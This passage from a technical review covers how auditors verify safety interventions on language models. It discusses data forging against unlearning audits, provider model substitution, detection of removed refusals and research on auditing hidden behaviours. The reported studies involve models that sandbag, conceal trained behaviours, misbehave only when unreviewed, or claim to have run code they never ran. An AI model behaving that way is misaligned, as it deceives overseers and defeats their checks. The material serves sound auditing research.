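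By November, internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A well-controlled steering experiment could estimate that effect.

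### Units with little public record

Deployed systems therefore provide substantial evidence on using directions for monitoring, some on using them for testing, and very little on using them to change the answers users receive. The evidence on data consists of Moonshot's comparison and, for fine-tuning, Anthropic's use of inoculation prompts.

Safety training routinely changes the weights of commercial models, but it doesn't limit the change to selected weights. Targeted edits such as ROME, masks that cut out harmful answers, and removable modules such as GRAM and REX are known from research models rather than products. Interventions on single neurons also have no comparable public record in a product.

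This is only weak evidence against these methods. A company might have tried an edit and dropped it because it damaged the model, or might use one today without announcing it.

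## Audits: checking that an intervention was made and still holds

When a developer announces that a model no longer contains hazardous biology knowledge, an outside auditor can test three claims: that the developer ran the filter, edit or training it described, that the model lost what it was supposed to lose, and that the model now in use is the one the developer tested. The first claim can be true even when the second is false. For example, Moonshot AI removed hacking data from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model remained very good at hacking.

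### What an auditor needs for each unit

| Unit | Procedure | Effect | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Corpus, filter code, training record | Comparison with an unfiltered model, relearning test | Hash of the weights |
| Weights | Versions before and after the edit | Tests of behaviour, relearning test | Hash, list of modules |
| Neurons | List of neurons, edited weights or code | Ablation, with random groups for comparison | New ablation after every update |
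| Directions | Vector, strength, run-time code | Tests with steering on and off, with control vectors | Run-time settings, new measurement after every update |

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and it changes if even one weight in the file changes. Auditors can use it to check any intervention that ends up in the weights, but not steering at run time, which leaves the file unchanged. The hash also changes after harmless operations, such as storing the weights at lower precision.

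An auditor can check some edits with simple arithmetic. If a developer has projected a direction r out of a matrix W, then rᵀW should be zero. In the earlier example, r was (0.6, 0.8) and the first column of the edited matrix was (−0.8, 0.6), so their dot product is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. An auditor with the weights and r could run this check on every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and repeat it after each update to see whether further training had reintroduced r.

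An auditor can just as easily confirm that a module is gone. After REX, the Qwen model should have 256 experts per layer, not 264. But this count confirms only that the experts were deleted. The model kept much of its biology knowledge afterward, so the auditor still has to test for that knowledge.

Interventions on neurons require more repeated checks. The auditor has to switch off the listed neurons again after every update, because training can move their function to other parts of the network, and a different group of neurons may have been able to perform the same function from the start.

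### Why the final weights can't prove unlearning

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's weights can't show whether a developer kept a promise to retrain the model without certain documents, because training on other data could have led to the same weights.

Each training step follows the average gradient over a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. In the one-weight model used earlier to explain influence functions, the gradient for a number z is θ − z, so the batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} both have an average gradient of θ − 3. A developer who trained on {1, 5} and has promised to forget the 5 could leave the model unchanged and write {2, 4} in the training log, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. An auditor who recomputes the step from the log will find nothing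 wrong.

They proved that forging becomes almost certain to succeed as batches grow, if the original and replacement data come from the same distribution. They also tested forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the example in question, kept the closest match, and reproduced training steps with an error of about 10⁻⁶ for batches of 1,000. They concluded that an audit can only verify that the developer ran a particular algorithm, and that the algorithm has to allow outside scrutiny.

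Later work makes forging look less practical. The attack depends on the auditor tolerating small errors, which is reasonable because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these rounding errors and found that the errors from existing forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who tolerates only rounding-sized errors would catch those forgeries.

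Exact forgeries may exist, but they would have to consist of valid training examples. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding them may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, for linear regression, the data points that exactly reproduce a given gradient have measure zero, so a randomly drawn point would practically never be one of them. Forging looks easy in the single-weight example because only one number has to match.

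These replies help an auditor who has the full log. The original objection still applies when an auditor has only the final weights, because the auditor then has no steps to recompute.

The objection seems less serious for dangerous capabilities than for privacy, where it started. Text about weapons-related biology isn't interchangeable with the rest of a corpus in the way that handwritten digits are with one another, so the assumption that the removed and remaining data share a distribution fails. Forging a log also doesn't change the model. If the model still has the biology knowledge, asking it about the subject should reveal that, or a relearning test should if the developer has suppressed the knowledge.

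### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a record that is harder to fake. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Before training, the developer also commits to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't search for convenient replacement batches afterwards.

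Repeating the whole training run would cost too much, so the auditor retrains a few segments between checkpoints and uses a cheaper test on the rest. Models briefly memorise what they have just read. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on the document)

and look at how much it rises from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose the auditor finds the cut-off below which 10% of held-out documents fall. If 2% of the documents that the developer claims to have used fall below it, then at most about 20% of them (2/10) can have been left out, because documents the model never saw should behave like held-out ones.

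In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the checks caught all the attacks then known from earlier work on training records. They can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original training run.

The memorisation test is better at showing that a developer used certain data than that they left data out. Choi and colleagues accept that any efficient check will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the true one in only a few data points. The 40,000 hazardous documents in the earlier filtering example would make up 0.02% of a corpus of 200 million. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for future research on how to verify that a dataset was not used. It also notes that the protocol requires developers to disclose confidential data, weights and code.

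Zero-knowledge proofs might ease the problem of confidentiality, because they show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies them to unlearning and adds a defence against forging. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs of training impractically slow. A proof of the computation also can't show that the developer described the data honestly.

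### Refuting a claim of unlearning

An auditor who can run the unlearning algorithm can test its effect directly. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeat an experiment many times. They choose half of a set of candidate batches at random, train a model on these and the retained data, and unlearn the chosen batches. Then they try to guess from the unlearned model which batches they had included. If unlearning worked perfectly, their guesses would be no better than chance.

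They convert the success rate into a minimum value for ε, where e^ε is the largest factor by which the probability of any outcome may differ between the unlearned model and one that never saw the data. At ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. For common methods, such as raising the loss on the forget set or fine-tuning on the retain set, the minimum frequently exceeded 50, which amounts to no guarantee because e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹. For two methods with mathematical guarantees, the minimum stayed very small.

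A small minimum doesn't confirm that unlearning worked, because another guesser might do better. The experiments used a set of labelled images and the text of Shakespeare. Running that many rounds of training on a large language model would be very expensive. As an alternative to comparing a model with a retrained one, which auditors generally can't do, *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) suggests testing whether the outputs are statistically independent of the removed information.

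### Which model is answering

Users of a hosted model can't compute a hash of its file. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might serve in place of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant or a different model altogether. Serving a variant without a promised safety edit would also be a substitution of this kind.

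*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a check for models whose weights the auditor has. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how likely that model was to produce the text the service returned. The check becomes difficult when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. If 1% of requests go to the substitute, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 test prompts will reach it.

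Honest providers can also cause false alarms, because they choose their own sampling settings and system prompts, usually without documenting them. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises existing tests for comparing the service with a single reference configuration, which makes a legitimate change look like a substitution. A company that adjusted the strength of a steering vector would presumably trigger the same alarm.

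### Detecting altered safety training from activations

Anyone can download an open model, remove its refusals and publish the result. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), published by Google Research, tests whether a scan of the model's activations can detect that the refusals were removed. The tool, AMS, measures the distance between the activations for harmful and harmless content, in units of σ.

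The study covers 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. AMS classified each model using thresholds set on the other 13, and was correct for 10 (71%). With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

Models with less separation tended to comply with more harmful requests (correlation −0.546), so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The researchers measured compliance with only 20 requests per model. The rank correlation was weaker (−0.423) and not statistically significant. The separation measurements are also noisy. Their 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4σ, which is more than the difference between some altered models in the table.

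| Kind of model | Separation | Refusal direction | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models and Dolphin variants, without safety training | 0.5–1.4σ | not reported | Low separation |
| Llama 3.1 with refusals ablated | 3.33σ | Cosine of 0.30 with the original | Low separation |
| Gemma 2 9B with refusals ablated | 4.54σ | Cosine of 0.84 with the original | Changed direction |
| DarkIdol, fine-tuned to comply | 5.45σ | Preserved | Nothing in the scan |

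DarkIdol complied with 97% of the harmful requests, although its activations separated harmful from harmless content very well. The model apparently still represents this distinction, but the distinction no longer leads it to refuse. A scan like AMS could flag models for closer inspection, but a pass is weak evidence that the safety training is intact.

### Audits with persona directions

Steering vectors can also serve to survey a model's traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, did this for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They computed a difference in means for each trait, steered at several layers and strengths, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. They then gave each trait one of three labels:

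- **Natural:** the model scores at least 70 without steering, and steering adds at most 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the model starts below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** steering adds less than that, or the protocol can't produce a usable vector.

Qwen had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and 1 intractable one, while gpt-oss had 29 natural, 18 steerable and 6 intractable. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering had the largest effects on traits that developers try to avoid, including hallucination and sycophancy.

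One of the intractable traits in gpt-oss was "evil". The standard protocol averages over evil responses, which the model refused to write. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a public fine-tuned version that did write them, and added it to the original model. At the best setting, the original's average evil score reached 61.6, though with a standard deviation of 44. The model still refused in some cases because it detected, while reasoning, that it was moving towards harmful content.

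Failing to extract a direction for a trait is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks it. The size of the effect is less certain, because Zeng and colleagues tested no random or shuffled vectors for comparison and used gpt-oss itself as the judge.

A full sweep of one trait took 12.6 hours for gpt-oss on an H200 processor, or about 670 hours for all 53 traits. That is a lot of computing time to repeat after every update, and nobody yet knows whether the labels still hold after fine-tuning. A faster method based mainly on the score without steering gave the same label as the full sweep for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. But it doesn't measure a direction, so it can't confirm that a steering vector still works.

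Companies that use several vectors should also have them tested together. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen towards two traits at once, both traits came out much weaker than when steered separately in 40 of 171 pairs. Every trait in those 40 pairs was steerable on its own.

### Auditors with different kinds of access

Several recent exercises have compared what auditors can find with access to data, activations or training. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent different tools and asked it whether someone had fine-tuned a GPT model for harmful purposes. The agent audited each of eight attacks and five harmless cases 20 times. The table shows the share of harmful cases it detected.

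| Access | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0% | 1.4% |
| A standard test with harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Fine-tuning data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The data were far more useful than questions, because they can contain the trigger or cipher that the agent has to try. The best result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, is fragile. There were only 100 audits of harmless cases per set of tools, so that rate is a single false alarm, and ruling it out would reduce detection to 6.2%. The smaller set of tools with an adapted test seems safer.

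In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that access to activations helped less than one might expect. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent that could only chat with a model included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue.

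Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by almost four points. Steering towards honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%, and the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

Human auditors also struggled in an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed some of their abilities in tests. The other team spent up to 160 working hours questioning the models and using probes. It classified one model correctly and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbaggers. When allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

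Training was still the most informative method. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, which made the results hard to interpret. The experiment is a warning for developers who claim to have removed a capability because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, shallow unlearning could accidentally produce a sandbagging model.

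Researchers had altered all these models on purpose, and Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) found that the way researchers alter a model affects what auditors can discover. In one set of 19 models, a tool that reads early predictions from the middle layers worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Crude training could therefore make activation tools look worse than they are. But Sheshadri and colleagues think narrow fine-tuning may make hidden behaviour easier to find than in an ordinary model, so the exercises could make auditing look either less or more effective than it is.

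### After a clean audit

An audit may find nothing because it used the wrong prompts, as with the models that were misaligned only under certain conditions. Barez and colleagues warn that trying to provoke bad behaviour is also unreliable against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to appear aligned.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary tests can completely miss such a problem. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers, and five matching versions without the hidden behaviour. They could not tell the two groups apart using any of ten kinds of attack.

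They then fine-tuned every version on blatant examples of the misbehaviour but let only a random 5% of the weights change. The versions with the hidden behaviour learned the misbehaviour more strongly than the others. When all the weights could change, the difference disappeared because any version could then learn it.

The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but the model did not do it on the test prompts that Kane and colleagues used. After they trained 5% of the weights in a LoRA adapter on examples, the model's score for this behaviour reached 64% of its score after training the whole adapter. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found, the figure was 0%.

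The reasoning is the same as in a relearning test. The auditor needs permission to train the model but doesn't need to know the trigger. The auditor must also choose in advance which behaviours to train for, so a clean result covers only those behaviours. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.
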